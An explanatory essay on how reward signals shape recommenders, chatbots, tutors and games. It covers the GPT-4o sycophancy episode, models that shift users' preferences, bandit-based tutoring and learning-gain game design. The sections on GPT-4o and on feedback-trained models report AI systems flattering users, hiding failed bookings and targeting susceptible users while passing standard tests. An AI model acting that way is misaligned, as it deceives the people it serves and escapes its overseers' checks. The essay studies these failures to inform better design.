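In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally showed how approval ratings can distort a model's behaviour. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

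OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. During reinforcement learning, the company combines reward signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

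That can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

| Weight on the main signal | Weight on thumbs | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Both signals are the same as before, and the main one still has the larger weight, but the flattering reply now wins.

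Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

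The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the problem, because the model had been trained to win approval and the trial also measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The testers judged whether this was a good way to treat people. The Taipei researchers, by contrast with the trial, checked their tutor with an exam that played no part in its reward.

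OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would shift the reward from users' approval in the moment towards what they endorse on reflection. This still isn't the same as rewarding wellbeing, although the later post also mentions giving significant weight to "people's welfare". OpenAI didn't explain in either post how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

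### The case for engagement, and the alternatives

Companies have a practical reason to keep rewarding use, because every visit produces data, while surveys produce orders of magnitude less, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. They can also defend it on principle, because people choose what to do with their time. A company that hid angry political tweets for its readers' own good would be replacing their judgement with its own. The playtime studies strengthen this defence because they give companies little reason to tell adults to play less.

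The argument from choice is good for products that people can easily stop using and whose effects they can see. It's weak for moreish products, because the user chose to open the app, but the next forty items followed more or less automatically. The argument from quantity is weaker still. If sessions are long because the content is moreish, data from a billion of them still won't measure satisfaction or wellbeing, however precise the estimates are.

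*Surveys* are the most direct alternative. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check when engagement can be trusted, rather than to replace it. A company could ask a sample of users how satisfied they were after a session. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish and the company should rely less on engagement. It could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. But it shouldn't simply minimise the time that people regret, because that time would be zero if nobody used the app. Surveys have other problems. Most people don't answer them, the posts Twitter users said they wanted left out their opponents, and GPT-4o's users liked being flattered.

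*Delayed outcomes*, such as loneliness after a month, come closest to what matters, but they take a long time to measure. To compare two versions of a chatbot with a single survey, a company would need about 1,600 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. That is easy for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Training on such an outcome is much harder because, as with the exam in Taipei, the system would get only one score for hundreds of choices.

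For now, measures of wellbeing seem better suited to deciding whether to release a version than to rewarding individual replies. Someone still has to choose the measure, and the choice can affect the conclusion. The participants who gave up AI for two weeks were less lonely, but there was no significant difference in mood. A company that keeps adjusting its product until it passes the same questionnaire also turns the questionnaire into another proxy for wellbeing.

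*User controls* leave more of the decision to the person. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would let users choose among several default personalities, since no single one could suit 500 million people a week. Some apps let people insert reminders to take a break, and the two-selves model illustrates their effect. In the feed with p = 0.8, sessions average six items and have a net value of 0 to the user. If one item in ten is replaced with a break that is worth nothing in itself, doesn't hook the impulsive self and leaves the user's interest in the content unchanged, sessions shorten to about 4.8 items, including breaks, and the net value rises to 1.2. In a feed that wasn't moreish at all, the same breaks would lower the value slightly, from 4 to about 3.8.

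Controls work only if people use them, and Milli and colleagues note that companies rarely see signals like a click on "do not recommend". Someone who knows they scroll too much may schedule breaks in the afternoon and switch them off at midnight. Someone who likes flattery may pick the most flattering chatbot personality and still be pleased with it a year later, perhaps because the flattery has changed what they want from a conversation.

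## When the system changes what people want

The fourth premise of Li's argument is that a feed, a game or a chatbot can earn more reward by changing the people who provide that reward. For example, if a chatbot's flattery gives people a taste for flattery, they will rate its next flattering reply more highly. The reward rises even though the replies are no better.

Suppose a girl solved one maths puzzle a day on an app in September and solves five a day in December. Any of four things may have changed:

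- A belief: she has found out that an entrance exam includes such puzzles.
- A skill: she can now solve in two minutes what used to take her ten.
- A habit: she opens the app at breakfast without really deciding to.
- A preference: she now likes puzzles more than drawing.

A learning app can change a student's beliefs, skills, habits or preferences, and its records could look the same in all four cases. Her school can check a belief against the facts and a skill with a test, and it can ask whether she wants to keep a habit. A preference is harder to check because she will judge the change by her new preferences.

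Methods that learn a reward from clicks or ratings can't reliably separate changes in what people want from changes in what they believe. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) therefore use the term "cognitive state" in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* for everything in a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome. They think a change in belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two.

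### Evidence that products change their users

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not change their party loyalty.

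Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. The algorithm had led new users to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches a system off can therefore miss the influence the system has already had.

Chatbots can also affect what people choose next. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, and were then assigned a partner at random. After five minutes of texting, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose a chatbot for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

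About two thirds of the participants had preferred the chatbot at the start, so most of this gap seems to come from people warming to humans after talking to one. Much of the change may also be in beliefs, since people found the chatbot more supportive, and the strangers less judgemental, than they had expected. Shi and colleagues also analysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial run with OpenAI. In that trial, daily use did shift people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

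Broader values may change too. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a preregistered study of 200 adults, reports that a short conversation with a chatbot about someone else's dilemma temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. The comparison group read a fixed AI-written reply, which isolates the effect of the conversation.

### Which self should count?

Carroll and colleagues' framework divides the state into the outside situation, s, and the person's cognitive state, θ. An action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good under one θ and bad under another.

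Suppose an app has three periods with a user. It can give a lesson in each period, or it can spend the first period persuading the user to like short clips and then show a clip in each of the other two. The user values a clip at 3 before the persuasion and would value it at 10 afterwards. Both before and after, the user values a lesson at 5 and the persuasion itself at 0.

| Plan | Value by the original self | Value by the persuaded self |
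|---|---|---|
| Three lessons | 15 | 15 |
| Persuasion, then two clips | 6 | 20 |

A program that adds up the user's reactions as they happen will choose persuasion, because 20 is more than 15. But the clips are worth only 6 points by the user's original valuation, and the other 14 come from changing that valuation.

The choice also depends on how far ahead the program plans. Over two periods both plans score 10, but over ten periods persuasion scores 90 and the other plan scores 50. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of problems. If a person's average reward after being influenced would be higher than the best available without influence, a program that adds up reactions will choose to influence that person once it plans far enough ahead.

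Planning less far ahead is only a partial remedy. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces the user's trust later, so only a program that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. A short horizon also prevents the program from planning a course of lessons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could use. In the table, "without the app" means the user gets 0 and keeps the original valuations.

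| Objective | Whose valuation counts | Choice in the example | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self living through each period | Clips | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Clips | Ignores every earlier self's objections |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Lessons | Can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The self the user would have become without the app | Lessons | Can't aim to improve on how people would have developed anyway |
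| Constrained real-time reward | The self in each period, but the plan must not change how the user develops | Lessons | May forbid almost everything |
| Myopic reward | The current self, for the current period only | Lessons | Can't plan, and still permits clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer declares correct | Depends on the self | Someone has to pick the self |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every self must do at least as well as without the app | Either | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

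The last objective also rules out a plan if another acceptable plan is better for at least one self and no worse for the others. It permits both plans here because both selves prefer either plan to nothing and disagree about which is better. If the user would otherwise have spent the time on something worth 4 per period to both selves, the total to beat would be 12. Only the lessons would then pass, because the clips would fall short by the original valuation. So the objective that looks most cautious depends heavily on a guess about what people would do without the product.

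Existing methods resemble several of these objectives. Training a recommender to maximise total clicks over time is close to optimising real-time reward. Ordinary RLHF is close to optimising final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Training a chatbot for long conversations against a reward model fitted beforehand is closer to optimising initial reward.

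In the clips example, the original self's wishes seem to matter more, because the user never asked to be persuaded and the persuasion only changed their standards so that the clips looked good. But the original self's wishes shouldn't always take priority. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if he was miserable.

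#### The same numbers with opposite answers

Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula based only on the valuations can settle the matter. In one of their examples, a feed can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He initially values being left alone at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he values seeing another at 100 and being left alone at −100. Showing him conspiracy theories for three periods gives a real-time total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone gives 30.

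In the other example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, but most people would object to what the feed does to Bob, while many would welcome the trainer.

One could reply that the descriptions are incomplete because they omit that Bob's new beliefs are false and that Diana's exercise is good for her. Adding these facts does seem to distinguish the two cases, but someone has to decide whether truth and health belong in the description and how much they matter.

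Once someone has made that decision, developers can use standard reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective that scores whole histories produces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, provided the program remembers what has happened. The hard part is choosing the objective, as it was for the teachers who disagreed about drill and games.

### Penalising changes in preference

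In an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to build one answer into a recommender. They simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever the users expected to be easy to satisfy. They then trained a model on records of what users had been shown and what they chose, and used it to predict how users' tastes would change under a new recommender.

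The penalised recommender had to satisfy users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed "naturally". The researchers approximated natural development by showing users random items. The table gives results for training and scoring with the simulated users' true preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences | Total |
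|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its users ended up with items they would originally have found worthless. The penalised recommender's higher total was expected, because it was maximising that total. It's more encouraging that the method still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users. Scored by the true preferences, the penalised version totalled 15.52 and the ordinary one 3.36.

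The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which a company might not accept. The researchers had made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender would gain by moving people towards those tastes. The experiment shows that a penalty can work where this incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the incentive is on real platforms.

"Natural" is also a doubtful standard. A random feed changes people too, and tastes that develop without interference aren't necessarily good. Companies would also find it hard to make the comparison, because most of their users have already used the algorithmic feed, like most of the users in the X experiment.

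### Learning which users are susceptible

A system can also raise its reward by finding people whose positive feedback is easy to win. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel and other bookings, risky decisions, and politics.

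Within a few rounds of training, the model learned harmful ways to win approval in each setting, although it had started with safety training. For example, it learned to hide failed bookings, because users reacted badly to being told about them and couldn't see what had happened.

The conversations about risky decisions fit the fourth premise most closely. The simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful, and those who went ahead gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to play down the drawbacks, which raised its reward by making users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

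In another version of the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users were susceptible. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with almost everyone else. It could identify these users from cues in the background information it had about each person.

Suppose most users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.2, while the susceptible 2% rate them 0.4 and 0.9.

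| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.792 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.214 |
| Harmful encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 0.802 |

Treating people differently earns the highest rating. But the average rises by only 0.01, so a developer watching it would hardly notice the change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't reveal it either, because after training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored about the same as the original.

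Two safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in conventional safety examples, even as up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. But when bookings failed, filtering stopped the model from lying about success and led it to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

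No real users took part, so the 2% figure isn't an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. And in the conversations about personal problems, the model exploited wishes its users already had. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to rely on average satisfaction. Paid raters are somewhat safer than users as a source of rewards, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its output.

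Developers have since used feedback from real users in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts which of Meta AI's replies will get a "Love" reaction, combined with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers another commercial chatbot, advises against training directly on user feedback like this. Its developers found that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and often gave one when saying goodbye. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers and friendly farewells. After a failed experiment, the developers used its predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies.

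### Could a tutor avoid influencing people?

A tutoring system has to change its pupils, because a pupil who leaves a lesson with the same beliefs and skills has learned nothing. The simplest remedy, forbidding systems from changing people at all, would therefore stop it from teaching.

A more plausible rule, that a tutor may change beliefs and skills but not preferences, is hard to follow because skills change what people enjoy. A child who can't read has no favourite author, and someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can't enjoy a chess combination. Schools also try to change preferences on purpose. A teacher who wants children to still like mathematics at the end of the year would want a tutor to influence how they feel about it.

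*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence instead of banning it, with one cap on the total change in a person's preferences over a period and another on the change at each step. For education, it suggests that the right comparison may be a human tutor instead of no intervention. This approach is more sensible than treating every change as damage. But a single good book can change what a teenager wants to do in life, while a feed could make someone slightly more hostile to their neighbours every week without exceeding the cap on each step. The cap on total change would eventually stop the feed's influence, but it would also prevent a change as large as the one the book caused.

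Holding a system to people's past preferences also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values shift between generations and when circumstances change, so such a system will gradually stop serving people.

For teaching, a better approach is to let the tutor influence pupils but reward it for something that their changed tastes can't alter. A pupil who has come to love a tutor will rate its lessons more highly, but that doesn't change whether their answer to ½ + ⅓ is correct. In the Taipei trial, students' feelings about the software could affect their exam marks only by affecting how they worked. A tutor rewarded for pupils' scores on unaided tests might still change what they like, but this would increase its reward only if they also learned more.

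The fourth premise is therefore much weaker for teaching fractions than for running a feed. It becomes stronger when a school also wants pupils to enjoy mathematics, because the school then has to reward the tutor for a reaction that the tutor can influence.

### Where teaching ends and manipulation begins

If some influence on preferences is acceptable, designers need a way to recognise the unacceptable kind. Three common proposals are that the person should consent to the influence, that it should be open, and that the person should endorse it afterwards.

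*Consent* explains why Diana's trainer seems acceptable if she signed up for nudges. But teaching six-year-olds to read isn't manipulation, even though they don't consent to it. Adults can also consent without knowing what they are agreeing to. Someone who joins a language app to learn Spanish has agreed to practise, but hardly to feel anxious whenever they miss a day.

*Transparency* rules out hidden persuasion, such as concealing a failed booking. But a teacher who uses a pizza to introduce fractions doesn't have to announce the plan first. People can also be influenced even when they know how it's being done, as when a player knows exactly why a game offers a bonus that expires at midnight and still stays up to collect it.

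Under *later endorsement*, piano practice counts as good for a pupil who hated it but is grateful for it at thirty. But the user whom the app persuaded to like clips would also endorse the change, and so would Bob. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and she ends up truly content. A person's approval is weak evidence that a system treated them well if the system shaped that approval.

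Requiring all three wouldn't be enough either. A recruit may join a high-pressure sales organisation willingly, know that it intends to make them care more about money, and later be proud of the result. Yet an ordinary primary school wouldn't meet the consent requirement.

Another approach is to look at the methods as well as the results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change, with experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Measuring both can catch failed attempts at manipulation and avoids treating every successful argument as manipulation. But any list of tactics will have gaps. A tutor could steer pupils from drawing to mathematics by telling them only true things, calmly and politely, and never mentioning anything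 good about drawing.

These tests are more useful for flagging suspicious changes than for judging them. A change that an adult didn't agree to, couldn't see and later resents is very unlikely to be good teaching. When the answers are mixed, someone whose preferences the system hasn't shaped should decide, such as a teacher or an outside reviewer. They could compare users with similar people who never used the product, and look separately at small groups who might be easy to exploit. But they would still need some idea of what counts as a good change.

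## Intrinsic motivation and flow as rewards

Li suggests that psychology could supply the reward, which implies that a change to a lesson or game is good if it leads people to find the activity worth doing for its own sake or to become completely absorbed in it. This suggestion is easy to misread because "intrinsic motivation" already has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to the program rather than the person using it.

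*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates the psychological meaning of intrinsic motivation with two classmates who have the same mathematics homework. One is intrinsically motivated because the homework is interesting, while the other does it to get a good grade.

Machine learning researchers borrowed the term "intrinsic motivation" for a reward that an artificial agent generates for itself. They mostly use such rewards when the task's own reward is rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a program earns nothing until it has made the long series of correct moves needed to reach a key or an exit. A program that moves at random hardly ever gets that far, so it has little to learn from. An extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places keeps it exploring.

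Li proposes rewarding a tutoring program when the *pupil* becomes curious. For the program, that is an external reward, and somebody has to measure the pupil's curiosity to supply it. If the program were instead given the kind of curiosity described above, it might set strange exercises just to find out how pupils respond to them.

### Four kinds of curiosity

The formulas that researchers wrote for machines may still be useful, because some of them also work with a person in the machine's place.

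| Kind of reward | What the agent earns it for | A version for people |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching situations it has rarely met | Show players places they haven't seen |
| Prediction error | Outcomes that it predicted badly | Surprise the player |
| Learning progress | Getting better at predicting or doing something | Set exercises on which the pupil is improving |
| Empowerment | Being where its actions have the most influence on what it observes next | Give the player choices with clearly different results |

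Novelty is the easiest part of intrinsic motivation to measure, since a program can count what it has shown someone. But a pupil who sees a new topic every five minutes may never learn any of them.

To use prediction error as a reward, the agent needs a model that predicts what will happen next. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe one version that compares the prediction with the real outcome and another that measures how much several models disagree. To use the first with people, a designer would have to know what the player expected. Rewarding surprise also has a known flaw, because random events never stop being surprising. An early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber therefore rewarded only novelty that the agent could learn to predict. The same flaw would affect a game, because a trapdoor that opens at random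 surprises players every time without teaching them anything.

Empowerment has the most precise definition. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe later:

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what it observes afterwards, and I is their *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the action fully determines the outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot on an open grid that can move in four directions has an empowerment of log₂4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the robot where it was,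 so there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment is about 1.58 bits. If a fault sends the robot in a random direction whatever it does, its empowerment is zero.

Salge and colleagues cite research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was higher. A game designer could use the measure to find choices whose options all lead to the same scene. However, it reflects how many different outcomes a player can bring about, not how much the differences matter. Choosing one of 16 hats gives a player 4 bits of empowerment, while deciding whether to spare a prisoner's life gives 1.

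Learning progress is the most promising for a tutor, because the program can estimate it from right and wrong answers.

### Choosing exercises by learning progress

Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, treat each kind of exercise as a slot machine with an unknown payout. A gambler who wants the best machine has to spend some money trying all of them, and the rest on the one that seems to pay best. Algorithms for this trade-off are called *bandits*. In the tutoring version, the payout is the pupil's progress:

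r = success rate in recent attempts − success rate in the attempts before those

Suppose a pupil has tried three kinds of exercise.

| Exercise | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Reward, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying in whole euros | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Giving change | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Giving change for two objects, with cents | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a program can set a pupil one of three exercises: one the pupil can already do, one that is somewhat harder, and one that is still too hard. The program should mostly set the second, because the first and third earn the same lower reward. A program rewarded for correct answers would choose the first.

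The algorithm keeps a weight, w, for each exercise and updates it after every attempt:

w ← βw + ηr

The setting β determines how quickly old progress fades, and η determines how much the latest progress counts. The program chooses exercises in proportion to their weights, except for a small share of random choices. If only the second exercise has a weight above zero and 10% of choices are random, the program sets that exercise about 93% of the time and each of the other two about 3%. The random choices are needed because the third exercise may become possible once the pupil can give change. When the pupil has mastered giving change, progress on that exercise stops, its weight falls and the program moves on to other exercises.

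Clement and colleagues call this method ZPDES, after the zone of proximal development. An expert specifies which exercises must come before others, and the program chooses only from those the pupil is ready for. The researchers added this limit partly because a program that explored freely would keep jumping between exercises that were too easy and too hard. Unlike knowledge tracing, ZPDES does not need estimates of how often pupils guess, slip or learn.

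They also tried RiARiT, which uses more expert knowledge. It estimates the pupil's level in each skill, from 0 to 1, and has a table of the level that each exercise requires. If a pupil with an estimated level of 0.5 solves an exercise that requires 0.7, the reward is 0.2 and the estimate goes up. The program can therefore earn rewards by correcting an estimate that was too low, even if the pupil has learned nothing new.

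### Two studies in Bordeaux

Clement and colleagues tested both methods with 400 children aged seven and eight from 11 schools in and around Bordeaux. The children had 40 minutes to practise arithmetic by handling money on a tablet, as a customer or a shopkeeper. Each class had four groups. One didn't use the software, one had exercises chosen by ZPDES, one had exercises chosen by RiARiT, and one followed a fixed sequence that an expert had designed.

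The table gives the average difficulty level that the children reached in each type of exercise.

| Type of exercise | Expert's sequence | RiARiT | ZPDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one object | 5.42 | 4.47 | 2.79 |
| Give change for one object | 1.66 | 1.74 | 2.01 |
| Buy two objects | 1.41 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| Give change for two objects | 0.14 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

Children got further with ZPDES than with the expert's sequence in three of the four types of exercise, although the difference for giving change for one object could be due to chance. They progressed much less in buying one object. With the expert's sequence, 75% of the children solved the hardest exercises of that type, and with ZPDES none did, because the program stopped setting them after measuring faster progress elsewhere. A school that cares a lot about those exercises might reasonably prefer the expert's sequence.

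These levels also partly reflect which exercises each program offered, since a child can't solve an exercise that never appears. The children took tests before and after, but Clement and colleagues compare the results of those who used the software with those who didn't. This comparison shows that practice helped, but not which way of choosing exercises helped most. RiARiT had worked better than ZPDES in simulations but worse in the schools, so results from simulated students may not hold for real ones.

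*Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger test, the 265-pupil trial that the Taipei researchers listed as a success for choosing exercises by recent progress. Children used the software in four sessions over two weeks, with exercises chosen either by ZPDES or by a fixed sequence, and took a 20-question test at the start and end. The average score rose from 6.74 to 9.38 with ZPDES and from 6.83 to 8.36 with the fixed sequence. The difference in improvement, about one question out of 20, was statistically significant.

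That is a worthwhile gain from a simple method, but two details limit what a school can conclude from it. The final test came at the end of the last session, so it didn't measure what the children would remember later. The fixed sequence also kept every child on each type of exercise until they got at least 75% right over four exercises, which may have wasted a lot of the faster children's time. A sequence that let them skip ahead might have done nearly as well.

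For Li's proposal, it matters more whether the children were better motivated. ZPDES is based on the theory that people enjoy learning progress in itself, so exercises chosen for progress should also be more motivating. However, the choice of algorithm had no significant effect on the children's scores on a 21-item motivation questionnaire. Children did report feeling better when they could pick the pictures in their exercises, but that was a separate feature of the trial. Among children who had ZPDES without this feature, the correlation between how much they learned and how motivated they were was only 0.07. The reward based on this theory improved learning, but there is little evidence that it did so by increasing motivation.

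### Noise, forgetting and slow skills

Learning progress is the difference between two success rates, each estimated from a handful of answers. Suppose the program compares the last four answers with the four before, and a pupil has a steady 50% chance of getting each one right. By luck alone, the last four will contain more right answers than the earlier four 36% of the time, and the program will record progress that hasn't happened. If another pupil's true success rate has risen from 20% to 50%, the program still has a 28% chance of recording no progress or a decline. Clement and colleagues mention distraction and mistakes in using the software as further sources of error.

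Comparing two sets of 20 answers would cut the noise by more than half. But the pupil would have to do 40 exercises of one kind before the program could estimate whether they were useful, and by then their usefulness might have changed.

Forgetting causes a different problem. If a pupil could subtract in March but has forgotten some of it by May, their success rate might fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The formula gives this a reward of −0.3, which steers the program away from subtraction just when the pupil needs to review it. If a designer rewarded only improvements, the pupil's recovery from 0.6 to 0.9 would earn the same reward as learning something new, and a program that planned far enough ahead could earn more by letting pupils forget and relearn a skill than by teaching it properly once. ZPDES doesn't plan ahead, so it wouldn't pursue this strategy, but it also has no incentive to schedule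 review before a skill fades.

Some valuable skills improve slowly. Clement and colleagues assume that faster progress is better, which makes sense when all the exercises belong to the same short course, but less sense when a child could spend the afternoon either memorising capital cities or learning to write a clear paragraph. The success rate at naming capitals might rise by 0.4 in an hour, while the rate for writing rises by 0.02 a week for years. Even with 20 answers on each side of the comparison, chance could easily move the difference by 0.15, so the program couldn't distinguish slow progress from none. Other skills seem not to improve at all and then improve suddenly. A pupil who has failed ten algebra problems in a row may be close to understanding or nowhere near it, and the measured learning progress is zero in either case.

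The expert's list of exercises keeps these problems manageable because the program chooses only among comparable exercises. A teacher can also reserve time for writing, regardless of the program's estimates. Within those limits, learning progress has an advantage over the engagement rewards in earlier sections, because keeping a pupil busy produces no reward unless the pupil's answers also improve.

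### Games that players can get better at

Players also learn, and the game designer Raph Koster has argued that learning is what makes games fun. If so, a program could judge a game by how much people improve at it. In 2008, Schmidhuber and Julian Togelius generated simple games automatically and scored each one by how well a neural network learned to play it.

Cheng (2026), in *PlayCraft*, applies the idea with much more capable players. The method starts from a working game and improves it in three rounds:

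1. An AI agent plays the game ten times, for up to a minute each time. It sees only images of the screen and uses the ordinary controls. After each attempt, it writes a report on what happened and what it learned, which it can use in the next attempt.
2. A second agent reads the reports and estimates how beginners, intermediate players and experts would score.
3. The second agent rewrites the game so that beginners should get 10–30% of an expert's score, and intermediate players 50–70%.

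In the original Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle and a brick breaks after one hit. PlayCraft's version has armoured bricks that take three hits from below, and the ball passes through on the third. A skilled player can use the early hits to prepare a path through the wall.

To evaluate the finished games, Cheng had new agents play each one ten times. The *learning gain* is the average score in the last three attempts minus the average in the first three, as a percentage of the best score any agent achieved in that version. The table gives averages over ten games for agents of three levels of ability. For the middle column, an agent rewrote the games towards the same targets using only the code, without reports from a player.

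| Ability of the player agent | Original games | Rewritten from the code alone | PlayCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.0 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| Medium | 17.5 | 23.5 | 31.5 |
| High | 12.4 | 16.1 | 34.3 |

PlayCraft clearly gave the stronger agents more to learn, and the play reports seem to have helped. But some games got worse. In one where the player moves cans with a robotic arm, PlayCraft made the wrist sway under the weight. The medium agent's learning gain fell from 48.4 to 16.1, possibly because the sway made it hard to repeat a technique that had worked. But results for single games are noisy because each comes from only three runs. In the original version of a running and jumping game, the gain was 38.6 for the weakest agent and −6.0 for the strongest.

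No people took part in the evaluation. PlayCraft relies on the assumption that agents learn games much as people do, which Cheng acknowledges "remains unverified". One reason to doubt it for games that depend on reflexes is that Cheng's software paused the game after every second of play while the agent decided its next move. Someone playing Flappy Bird gets no such pauses, so a challenge that an agent solves by thinking might depend on reaction time for a person.

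Cheng used learning gain to evaluate the games, not as a reward for training. A program trained on it could increase its reward by making players start badly. Suppose players of one version improve from 50% to 70% of the best score. In another version, confusing controls limit players to 10% at first, but they eventually work out the controls and also reach 70%. The gain is 20 points in the first version and 60 in the second, so the confusing controls would triple the reward. Cheng's instructions guard against this by requiring games to stay visually clear and to build on abilities that players already have. But those requirements come from a designer's judgement about what makes a good challenge, which the score doesn't measure.

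People also play for reasons other than mastery. Someone who waters the crops in a farming game after a long day at work may not want to get better at it.

### What flow is

*Flow* is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for being completely absorbed in an activity. The theory usually lists nine features. Three are conditions for getting into flow:

- The challenge matches the person's skill.
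- The goals are clear.
- Feedback is immediate and easy to interpret.

The other six describe the experience. People in flow concentrate fully, act without having to think about each movement, feel in control and stop being self-conscious. Time seems to pass unusually quickly or slowly, and the activity feels worth doing for its own sake. A rock climber on a hard but manageable route is a typical example. The climber has a clear goal, which is to reach the next hold, and knows at once whether the move has worked.

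The theory appeals to designers because the conditions are things they can control. It has also influenced machine learning. Salge and colleagues describe the *autotelic principle*, proposed by Luc Steels, as an attempt to formalise flow for artificial agents. ("Autotelic" means done for its own sake.) The agent tries to stay in a state where learning is challenging but not overwhelming. As with curiosity, the original purpose was to motivate the agent, but a tutor or game could use the same principle to choose tasks for a person:

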